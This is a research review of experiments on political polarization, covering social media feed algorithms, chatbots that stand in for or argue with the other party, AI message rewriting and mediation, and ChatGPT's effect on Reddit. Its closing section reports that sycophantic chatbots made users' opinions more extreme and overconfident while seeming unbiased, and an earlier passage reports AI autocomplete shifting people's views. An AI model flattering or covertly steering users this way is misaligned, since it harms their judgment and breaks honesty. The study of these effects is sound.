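During the 2020 election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed users' feeds in several ways. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, limited reshared posts, removed political ads and reduced posts from like-minded sources. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, none of these changes affected polarization.

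Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, report the experiment on like-minded sources, which had 23,377 participants. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated participant's political leaning. These sources supplied 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The treatment group also saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet affective polarization and seven other political attitudes did not measurably change.

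In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm had no significant effect on affective polarization. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm on shifted some opinions to the right among people who had previously used the chronological feed, for instance about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but switching it off had no comparable effect among people already using it.

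Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss harm the algorithm has already done, which may be why the chronological feed changed nothing on Facebook. But this doesn't explain the result for affective polarization on X, because switching the algorithm on didn't affect that either.

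### Why the results differ

Statistical power, an experiment's ability to detect an effect of a given size, explains much of the apparent conflict. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the effects found elsewhere were small enough for it to miss. The five prosocial algorithms together had an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found would be only about 0.1 standard deviations if ratings varied as much as animosity scores did in the megastudy. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues could probably have missed a very small effect too, because its margins of error for several other outcomes were roughly 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations.

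The Facebook changes may have had a small effect that went undetected because of low statistical power, or they may have had no effect because they didn't target hostile content. For example, Facebook pushed down a like-minded cousin's wedding photos as well as their rants about the other party. The prosocial ranking team thinks the choice of algorithm is the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's.

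The experiments on X offer some support for this explanation because they hold the platform constant. Replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, while moving hostile posts down reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments took place a year apart and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Removing hostile posts also can't be the only thing that works, since Add News removed nothing and reduced polarization as much as the algorithm that pushed toxic posts down.

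Facebook users also see little politics, so an algorithm has less hostility to remove from their feeds. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw in 2020. When Piccardi and colleagues screened X users, the median feed was 12.1% political, and the feeds of those who went on to take part averaged 32%. The studies used different software to identify political posts, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

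It is harder to tell whether X itself is unusual. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* changed feeds on all three platforms at once, so its survey results can't be neatly separated by platform. When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the reduction in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. That could mean X produced most of the effect, but the estimate was 0.027 again when the team kept people who used X for up to five minutes a week. These people would have seen few altered posts on X, so the other platforms probably contributed something.

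The timing of the study of Facebook's algorithm may also matter. After the 2020 election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation and criticizes the study for not accounting for them. If the normal feed contained less misinformation than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the harm the algorithm does at other times. But this is unlikely to be the main reason the study found no detectable effect on affective polarization, because the chronological feed on X had no detectable effect in 2023 either.

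A better test would compare a chronological feed with one that pushes hostile posts down, on the same platform at the same time. An experiment that compared only final ratings would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Surveying everyone beforehand would reduce that number, but recruitment would still be difficult. The prosocial ranking team screened over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment to get its 9,386 participants. Some of the team's members are now building tools that will let Bluesky users choose prosocial feeds.

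## Can a conversation with a chatbot reduce animosity?

A short conversation with a chatbot that speaks for the other party can raise warmth toward that party by roughly 4 to 12 points, but most of the gain disappears within a week. Chatbots that argue or ask questions can also make people's policy positions less extreme. In one experiment, that change was still detectable a month later, though the same conversations hardly improved feelings toward the other party.

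A chatbot is always available, while a video call or a game of Tango requires a Democrat and a Republican who are both willing to talk and online at the same time. Researchers can also decide which party the chatbot speaks for, which opinions it expresses and how politely it argues. That control makes it easier to find out which part of a conversation matters.

### A stand-in for the other party

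Synthetic contact is a conversation with a chatbot instructed to speak as a typical member of the opposing party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, by Lira Luttges and colleagues, tests it in five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans.

The researchers began by measuring how much people want to avoid such a conversation. In the first study, 608 people chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes and writing about their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the writing task until each participant found the two options about equally unpleasant. Participants had to carry out their final choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of writing about death, and three minutes with a bot as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes.

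The averages make the bot's advantage look more widespread than it was. The median was 3.38 minutes for a human partner and 3.00 for a bot, so the typical participant had little preference between them. Most of the difference came from a minority who would do a lot to avoid a human opponent. These people may be the hardest to recruit for conversation programs, so a bot could still help reach them. Their fears may also be exaggerated. Lira Luttges and colleagues found no insults or profanity directed at a partner in any of the conversations between participants and real opponents.

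In the second study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a bot how the other party thinks about environmental policy. Their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points (5.1 among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans). About half became warmer, and most of the others did not change. The study had no control group, so part of the increase could have come from answering the same question twice in a study that was plainly about the other party.

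The third study, with 679 Democrats, added two control groups. One chatted with a bot that debated whether cats or dogs are better, and the other played the arcade game Space Invaders. People who talked to a "Republican" bot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 after the chat about pets and 17.1 after the game (d = 0.58 and 0.59), so neither the novelty of chatting with an AI nor a pleasant break can explain the 12-point difference.

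The fourth study tested behavior. After five minutes with either an opponent bot or the cats-and-dogs bot, 1,069 participants chose between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and spending them writing about their own death. The conversation was chosen by 67% of those who had talked to the opponent bot and 61% of the control group. This result is more convincing than a warmer rating because participants again had to do what they chose. But the study didn't test how many would choose the conversation over something more tempting, such as looking at their phones.

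For this study and the next, the researchers rewrote the bot's instructions. They had originally told it only to answer honestly as a supporter of its party. The new instructions were to tell stories, be warm, admit where its own side gets things wrong, bring up shared values when they fit, and never pose as a human. This bot is more agreeable than many real partisans, so these two studies only weakly support the researchers' idea that an accurate portrait of an opponent is enough. The third study is better evidence because its bot had the original instructions and still had a large effect.

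### One week later

The fifth study measured how long the effect lasts. Lira Luttges and colleagues assigned 1,104 Democrats to talk for five minutes with either a Republican bot or the cats-and-dogs control bot. Immediately afterward, the Republican bot had raised warmth by 9.75 points compared with the control group (d = 0.46). Among the 924 participants who came back a week later, the difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero.

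Retention was therefore about 11%, which implies a half-life of roughly two days, shorter than the 3.5 days implied by the meta-analysis of short treatments. But many Democrats gave ratings at or near 0 in the second survey, and averages summarize such answers poorly. When the researchers compared participants' ranks instead of their raw ratings, about 21% of the effect remained, and the remaining effect was statistically significant. This implies a half-life of about three days, close to the meta-analysis estimate.

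The researchers also surveyed 543 participants from the third study a week after their ten-minute conversations. When they pooled both follow-ups, the remaining effect was d = 0.12, which was statistically significant. This figure is less reliable than it looks because the third study had not measured warmth before the conversations, so the pooled analysis couldn't adjust for starting warmth. In the fifth study, the effect was d = 0.11 without this adjustment and 0.05 with it, which suggests that the bot group was slightly warmer to begin with. The team also had not planned the pooled analysis in advance.

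The remaining effect was larger among the more partisan half of participants (d = 0.26 in the pooled data). If this holds up, it would be valuable, because brief treatments might be expected to work best on people who hardly need them. But in the fifth study's planned test, the difference between stronger and weaker partisans was not significant.

### Why an inaccurate bot made beliefs more accurate

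A chatbot that claims to speak for Republicans could teach Democrats a caricature. Lira Luttges and colleagues checked for this in their second study by having participants and bots rate the same six statements, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible." Participants also guessed how the other party would answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more concern for the environment, the averages were:

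| | Real party members | Opponents' guess | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented, with the Republican bot expressing less concern about the environment than real Republicans do and the Democratic bot expressing more than real Democrats do. But the level of concern Democrats had guessed for Republicans was, on average, 1.57 points too low, while the Republican bot's was only 0.64 too low, so a Democrat who believed the bot would have ended up closer to the truth.

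It is less obvious why Republicans' beliefs improved, because their average guess was already more accurate than the bot's. The reason is probably that individual guesses missed in both directions, so the errors largely canceled out in the average. Individual Republicans were off by about 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.43 for the bot, so many of them could still learn from it. After the conversation, their average error fell to about 0.54, while Democrats' fell from 1.68 to 1.05.

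By the same reasoning, a Republican who had guessed Democrats' views correctly would become less accurate by trusting the Democratic bot. On a subject where people already understand their opponents well, a bot that exaggerates those opponents' views could make most users' beliefs less accurate. The researchers compared the bots with real partisans only on the environment, so nobody knows how accurate the bots were on immigration, the subject of the fourth study.

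Correcting misperceptions may partly explain why people became warmer. Among Democrats, those whose beliefs improved most also tended to warm most, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Among Republicans the two were unrelated (−0.01), so something else must have made them warmer.

Lira Luttges and colleagues also argue that what the bots said mattered more than how kindly they said it. A language model scored all 4,012 conversations, and the opponent bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bots mainly in how much they contradicted stereotypes (2.83 against 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 5). But the scoring rules gave the lowest score to any bot that did not represent a social group, so a bot that talked about pets could hardly score higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what caused the warmth. The third study provides better evidence. Its cats-and-dogs bot came across as slightly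 more empathetic than its Republican bot, yet people who had talked to the cats-and-dogs bot were 12 points colder toward Republicans than those who had talked to the Republican bot.

### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

A Democrat who talks to a Republican about guns usually expects to disagree, so it is hard to tell whether the conversation's effect depends on the partner's party or opinion. Kim, Seckin and colleagues separated the two with a chatbot in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and explain their position on it. Each person then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a bot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

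This two-by-two design produces four kinds of partner. Kim and colleagues used the ally who agrees as the baseline, because people mostly discuss politics with others on their own side who share their views. The table shows how each of the other three partners changed the gap between in-party and out-party warmth compared with that baseline.

| Partner | Change in gap | Main source of the change |
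|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | −5.29 | Out-party warmth rose by 4.27 |
| Ally who disagrees | −3.12 | In-party warmth fell by 2.28 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.02 | Out-party warmth rose by 2.28 |

The disagreeing ally is a real example of the problem with the gap score, because it narrowed the gap as much as the disagreeing opponent did, but mainly by making people colder toward their own party.

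Kim and colleagues are cautious about the effect of the disagreeing opponent because it disappeared when they analyzed only participants who had correctly identified the bot's position. They had told the bots to stay civil, and some participants may have mistaken a polite opponent for one that agreed with them. The effect of the agreeing opponent was more robust, appearing among both Democrats and Republicans and for both economic and more divisive topics.

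Kim and colleagues attribute these results to surprise. A Republican who opposes gun control only confirms what a Democrat already expects, but one who supports it gives her reason to doubt that she can infer people's opinions from their party. Synthetic contact may work similarly. Nearly half of the opponent bots' messages contradicted a stereotype, for example when a "Republican" said that protecting the environment is important. Such a bot is an opponent in name but agrees with much of what a Democrat believes.

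A chatbot that takes the other party's side but agrees with the participant can also mislead. After talking to one, participants thought the other party's position was 11.3 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. The bot agreed with every participant in that group, regardless of what most members of its party think, so the conversations may have corrected misperceptions on some issues and created new ones on others.

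The comparison group chatted with an agreeing ally, and no group talked about pets or played a game. If a short chat with an ally makes people more partisan, part of the 5.29-point difference is harm that the other participants avoided. But everyone talked about politics with a partisan bot, so participants had less chance to guess which answers the researchers hoped for than those in the synthetic contact studies. That may be one reason the gains in out-party warmth were smaller here than the 10 to 12 points in those studies.

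Participants enjoyed the surprising conversations less. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with an agreeing opponent than with an agreeing ally, and 0.80 points lower with a disagreeing ally. If people could choose their own chatbot, many would presumably pick the one that shares both their party and their opinion.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants completed what looked like an unrelated survey. All the effects on feelings had disappeared, and so had the belief that the other party's position was closer to their own. The only effect that remained was among people who had talked to a disagreeing ally, who still thought their own party was further from their position, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 at first.

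### Bots that argue

The bots in these studies represented a party, and most did not try to change anyone's mind. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a bot that tried to moderate people's views. In December 2024, 811 Americans chatted with a bot for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. The study measured opinions on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant keeping support at its current level, and it excluded anyone who already held that position. One bot used fact-checked arguments to move people toward the midpoint. The control bot discussed the same subject but had instructions to make people feel confident in their existing opinion.

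The persuasive bot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control bot did, and narrowed the difference between liberals and conservatives by 15%. Most participants did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger shifts by a minority. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the effect, because the control bot was meant to keep opinions where they were.

Feelings changed much less. The bot had no significant effect on how much participants liked people who disagreed with them about Ukraine, or on whether they thought such people shared their moral values. It did make participants more likely to say they understood the other view. Participants enjoyed and trusted the persuasive bot less than the control bot, but said they learned more from it.

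About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the Ukraine question again in a survey that Walter had disguised as a separate study. The effect on opinions was still statistically significant. The disguise makes it unlikely that participants were trying to please the researcher.

In a second experiment, this time on immigration, Walter compared a persuasive bot with human persuaders and a written list of arguments. Each human persuader was on the opposite side of the issue from the participant and would earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's opinion. The list contained the arguments that the bot and the human persuaders could use. People in all three groups moved toward the middle, and the differences between the groups were not significant. If anything, the list worked best. The bot used more arguments than the human persuaders did, but among people who chatted with the bot,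 those who saw more arguments moved less.

A bot that does no better than a page of text isn't worth building unless people are more willing to use it. Participants did enjoy the bot more than either alternative. But this experiment had no untreated group, so it can't show how much effect any of the three had. All participants began away from the middle, so careless or random changes in their answers could alone have reduced the average distance from it.

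Talking to the bot had a slightly better effect on feelings. Afterward, people agreed 2.9 points more that their opponents on immigration shared their moral values, while the human conversations slightly lowered agreement, though not significantly. This fits an argument by Lira Luttges and colleagues that political disagreement is easier to discuss with a bot because nobody is there to judge you. But when participants divided a dollar with someone who disagreed with them, all three groups gave away between 20 and 25 cents on average.

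### Bots that listen and ask

The way a bot argues may affect people's feelings more than their opinions. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel report two experiments with 1,035 Americans. The bot argued against participants on the issue, out of four, on which their views were most extreme. One version of the bot was blunt, and another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a friendly chat about firefighters instead.

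Both versions moderated people's opinions by about the same amount compared with the control group (d = 0.28 for the blunt bot and 0.27 for the one that listened). But people who talked to the bot that listened felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control group did (d = 0.23), and much warmer than people who talked to the blunt bot (d = 0.55). The blunt bot therefore seems to have made people colder on the thermometer.

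People who had talked to the bot that listened were also more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them (d = 0.29 compared with the blunt bot). Hruschka and Appel measured all of this right after the chat, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit lasted. The benefit may also have been narrow. Participants copied the bot's considerate style while they talked to it, but when they later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, they were no more considerate than anyone else.

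Debating clubs often make students argue against their own view, on the theory that people are best at persuading themselves. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 527 Americans. Some defended their real position against a bot. Others argued against their real position while the bot defended it. A small group wrote essays without a bot.

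Defending one's own view reduced polarization more than playing devil's advocate did, both in feelings toward people on each side of the issue (d = 0.21) and in opinions (d = 0.20). This surprised the researchers, because playing devil's advocate had worked well in classrooms. They think this happened because devil's advocates spent the conversation reading fluent arguments for what they already believed, while people defending their own view had to read the best case for the other side. Devil's advocates became less hostile when the bot discussed the issue cooperatively than when it tried to win a debate (d = 0.26).

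Zhu and colleagues invited participants back after two weeks. Among people who had defended their own view, the improvement in feelings was gone. But the second session covered a new issue, so participants were rating different opponents, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how long the original effect lasted. Devil's advocates scored slightly higher than at the end of the first session on a test of how often they try to see other people's points of view (d = 0.17). The researchers suggest that they may have kept thinking about the arguments they had to invent. The finding was exploratory, and the group that wrote essays was too small by then for a useful comparison.

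A bot can also make people think without supplying any arguments, by asking them in a Socratic dialogue to explain the reasons for their position. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, on gun regulation based on mental health, a bot's questions moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflective paragraph, getting help from an AI with one's emotions or having an AI correct one's grammar. Braley (2025) registered a trial, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, with the same subject and similar treatment groups.

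The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments than those who only had their grammar corrected. The change was largest for abortion, where the two parties already agreed most, and was concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinions or had little contact with the other party. Participants considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not improve. Only some of the effects remained after a month, and little changed on issues that the conversations had not covered.

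### The experiments side by side

Effects in this table are differences from the control group.

| Study | Partner's role | Control | Outcome | Immediate effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, fifth study | Typical Republican | Bot debating cats and dogs | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | +9.75 points (d = 0.46) | d = 0.05 after a week, not significant |
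| Kim and colleagues | Opponent who agrees | Ally who agrees | Gap in party warmth | −5.29 points | No effect after a month |
| Kim and colleagues | Ally who disagrees | Ally who agrees | Gap in party warmth | −3.12 points | No effect after a month |
| Walter, Ukraine | Persuader for the middle position | Bot supporting existing opinion | Distance from middle of a 7-point scale | −0.39 points | Still significant after a month |
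| Hruschka and Appel | Critic who listens | Chat about firefighters | Warmth toward people who disagree | d = 0.23 | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Critic of participant's own view | Bot defending that view against a devil's advocate | Gap in feelings toward the two sides | d = 0.21 | Gone after two weeks, on a new issue |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Questioner | Grammar correction and other tasks | Extremity of opinions | More moderate | Mixed after a month |

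The effect sizes are not directly comparable, because one study's control bot talked about pets and the other's argued the participant's side. The thermometer questions also differed. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked about a whole party, while Hruschka and Appel asked about people who disagree with the participant on a single issue, some of whom may belong to the participant's own party.

The follow-ups suggest that the warmth fades, though. Whenever researchers found warmer feelings and checked again, the effect had disappeared or nearly disappeared. The clearest lasting effect is a change in an opinion rather than in feelings.

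### Do changed opinions outlast changed feelings?

There are good reasons to think that changes in opinion on an issue last longer than changes in feelings toward a party. Someone who hears a new argument about Ukraine can remember it and use it when he answers a survey about Ukraine a month later, and he may never hear anything that contradicts it. But everyday politics also affects his feelings toward a party, and may soon undo a change in them. People may also remember the opinion they gave and want to be consistent, whereas few remember whether they rated a party at 25 or 35.

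The experiment by Hruschka and Appel supports part of this account, because the blunt bot's arguments changed people's opinions without making them feel warmer. If opinions depend on arguments and feelings depend more on the encounter itself, it would make sense for the changes in opinion to last as long as people remember the arguments.

Research on conspiracy theories has had similar results. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, some of whom discussed it with a chatbot instructed to debunk it. These conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory. According to *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from ADL, the anti-hate organization that supported the study, the reduction lasted and participants also came to view Jews more favorably. People can dislike a group because of a false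 belief about it, so removing the belief might improve their feelings for longer than a pleasant chat would. Dislike of the other party may be based on fewer false beliefs, or on more true ones.

But changes in opinion often fade too. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used personalized AI conversations to increase support for transgender rights, but the gains had shrunk a week later. In the experiment on repeated messages, the effect of a single message about climate change had also mostly faded after a week. The mixed results after a month in *Beyond argumentation* suggest that whether a change lasts depends on the issue or the person.

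Changes in beliefs about where the parties stand do not reliably last either. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the belief that one's own party was further away lasted a month, but the larger change in beliefs about the other party did not. This may be because people constantly hear about the other party's extreme positions, which would quickly restore their old impression, and hear less about disagreements within their own party.

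Walter's study provides the best evidence that changed opinions last, but it can't show that feelings fade faster than opinions, because his bot barely changed most feelings. The other experiments can't show this either. Kim and colleagues tracked both feelings and opinions for a month, but their bots had not changed participants' own opinions. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured corrected beliefs only right after the conversation, so we don't know whether Democrats still had a more accurate picture of Republicans a week later, when most of the warmth had gone.

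A direct test of which lasts longer would use a bot that changes both people's opinions on an issue and their feelings toward opponents, such as the one that listened while it argued. It would ask the same people about both after a day, a week and a month. If the changes in opinion lasted longer, that would help with issue polarization but wouldn't necessarily reduce animosity. People who moved toward the middle on Ukraine felt no warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control group did.

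## What happens to hostility when AI edits, mediates or flatters?

AI that suggests more courteous wording can make political arguments feel more respectful, and AI that drafts joint statements can bring small groups closer to agreement. But assistants that agree with their users make those users' opinions more extreme and more certain. Most of this research measured wording, opinions or respect, so it is only indirect evidence about partisan animosity.

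These systems change what people write to each other or what they already believe when they meet, whereas the chatbots in synthetic contact stand in for an opponent.

### Rewording an argument about guns

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans to chat online about gun regulation with someone who disagreed with them (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In a randomly chosen group of chats, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. Before some of that person's messages were sent, the assistant offered three rewrites. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. "You people care more about guns than children" might become "I can see that owning a gun matters to you, but I worry about children's safety." The writer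 could send one of the rewrites, edit it or keep the original.

Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The new messages contained more agreement, acknowledgement and hedging than the originals, but covered the same topics.

The assistant mostly benefited the partners of the people who used it. Partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to listen to and respect people who disagree about guns. Users gained about as much in reciprocity but didn't rate their conversations as better. Opinions on gun laws changed no more than in chats without the assistant, as the researchers had intended.

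Among pairs who talked long enough for four suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was roughly 6 points. Argyle and colleagues take this as a sign that more help has a larger effect. But only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted that long, and people who keep talking to an opponent may respond better to courtesy than people who leave. When the team contacted participants again nearly three months later, it found no remaining effect. The effect of the perfect-day conversations had also disappeared after a similar period.

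AI help doesn't always make people feel more heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charity, and their average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with one. But a friendly group choosing between charities has little hostility to remove, so this study doesn't retest the gun experiment's finding.

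Writing assistance can also change the writer's opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI suggestions shifted people's views even when people ignored them. The gun assistant probably avoided this because its suggestions kept each writer's position. A tool that made messages more polite but also nudged them left or right could lower hostility while changing people's opinions.

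### Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for effects of ChatGPT's release in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They found slightly less hostility and toxicity but more ideological polarization.

Nobody had randomly assigned Reddit users to ChatGPT, so the team used a difference-in-differences design. It compared the three months before November 30, 2022, the release date, with the three months after, and then subtracted the change over the same dates a year earlier:

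effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

If toxicity usually rises by 0.001 in December but fell by 0.001 in the ChatGPT winter, the estimated effect would be −0.002. Subtracting the usual change removes seasonal patterns, such as people being more irritable around the holidays.

Software scored each comment for toxicity and for how close its language was to the word "hate", which the team used as its measure of hostility. To measure political slant, the team counted phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. On a scale from −1 to 1, comments by liberals moved 0.003 to the left after ChatGPT's release, and comments by conservatives moved 0.003 to the right.

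Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, and hostility by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, both declines of around 1%. Wang and colleagues describe the fall in toxicity as enough to move a typical comment into the least toxic fifth. Such a small change can move a comment that far in the ranking because a great many comments have almost the same low score. A regular reader of the forum would probably not have noticed the difference.

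The study has no comparison group that went through the same winter without ChatGPT, so anything else that set that winter apart could have caused the changes. The obvious candidate is the midterm election of November 8, 2022. If people argue more angrily during a campaign, the tone would have improved in December anyway, and there was no such campaign the year before. The team repeated its analysis with false start dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar rise in ideological polarization. But the tests it describes concern slant, so they do less to rule out that a post-election calm explains the fall in hostility.

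Differences between users raise the same doubt. The ideological shift came mainly from less active users, whose comments also became longer and more like AI text. Tone improved more among the most active users, who showed little sign of relying on ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and that other people adapted. That is possible, but people who never used ChatGPT would also have become more civil if everyone had calmed down after the election.

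It is also hard to know which comments involved AI. The detection software gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods predated ChatGPT. The team labeled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted and argues that random errors average out over millions of comments. But if the detector tends to mistake long, formal comments for AI text, its errors aren't random, and some of the results attributed to AI reflect formal writing instead.

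With that caveat, the comments labeled as AI-assisted suggest why slant and tone moved in different directions. These comments leaned toward the position they were replying to. A liberal who asks ChatGPT for a reply to a liberal post, for example, may get a longer and more polite version of the same argument. The same lean made replies to opponents more moderate, but this effect was weaker than the reinforcement among allies.

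Wang and colleagues call the change in tone a decline in affective polarization, which goes further than their evidence. Among conservatives, hostility fell by nearly the same amount in replies to other conservatives (0.0058) as in replies to liberals (0.0055). If hostility falls equally toward both sides, the gap between them stays the same. Someone who despises Republicans can also use ChatGPT to word a reply politely. The researchers warn that their results describe what people posted, not how they felt.

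### The Habermas Machine

Mediation goes further than editing because the AI writes on behalf of the whole group. Google DeepMind's AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

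About five people are asked a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning drafts. The members rank these themselves and privately criticize the winner. The system then uses the criticisms to write new versions, which the members also rank. A round takes about fifteen minutes, and the members never talk to each other directly, as when a human mediator goes back and forth between people in separate rooms.

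Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professional mediators.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within groups by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions, since each change moves the score by 40. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

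Other groups read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change, so seeing what other people think was not enough. The AI may not have been essential, because groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. Private mediation itself may produce the convergence, with AI making it fast and cheap.

The machine might just persuade the minority to give in. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, exactly their share of the group, and the revised ones gave them 0.36, more than their share. People's positions still moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

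These results concern positions on an issue. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes the machine as "decreasing polarization", meaning issue polarization. People may move closer on an issue without feeling much warmer toward those who disagree, as in Walter's experiment on Ukraine. The Habermas Machine might do better, because people can see that a statement they endorse includes their opponents' concerns, but finding out would require asking them how they feel about their opponents.

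Later work has mostly dealt with fairness and scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that the voting step makes it possible to decide openly how much weight minorities get, and that the system could in principle serve very large groups. But people may not want to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, particularly if they distrusted AI.

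Deliberation requires even willing participants to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This could help a city collect opinions on a new bus route, but it seems a poor way to reduce animosity through contact, because the people themselves would not meet.

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system designed to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. For example, a group might endorse a vague statement about "balancing rights and responsibilities" and never discuss what its members disagree about. The round of criticism lets members object to such a statement. But a system that looks for common ground is of little use to someone who thinks a question needs an open fight.

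### Assistants that agree with you

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them too readily. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 Americans, on how this affects political opinions. One chatbot was told to validate the participant's view, another questioned it, and a control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

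Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three designs:

| Experiment | Participants | Topics | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o |
| Second | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 |
| Third | 1,183 | Separated facts from validation | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini |

Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. This makes the problem hard for users to notice. A man who opposes gun control may think a chatbot is fair-minded when it gives him good arguments against gun control and none for it.

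In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts that supported or contradicted the participant's view, and others only agreed or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. If a developer removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts, people would therefore enjoy the assistant less, but it would still make their opinions more extreme.

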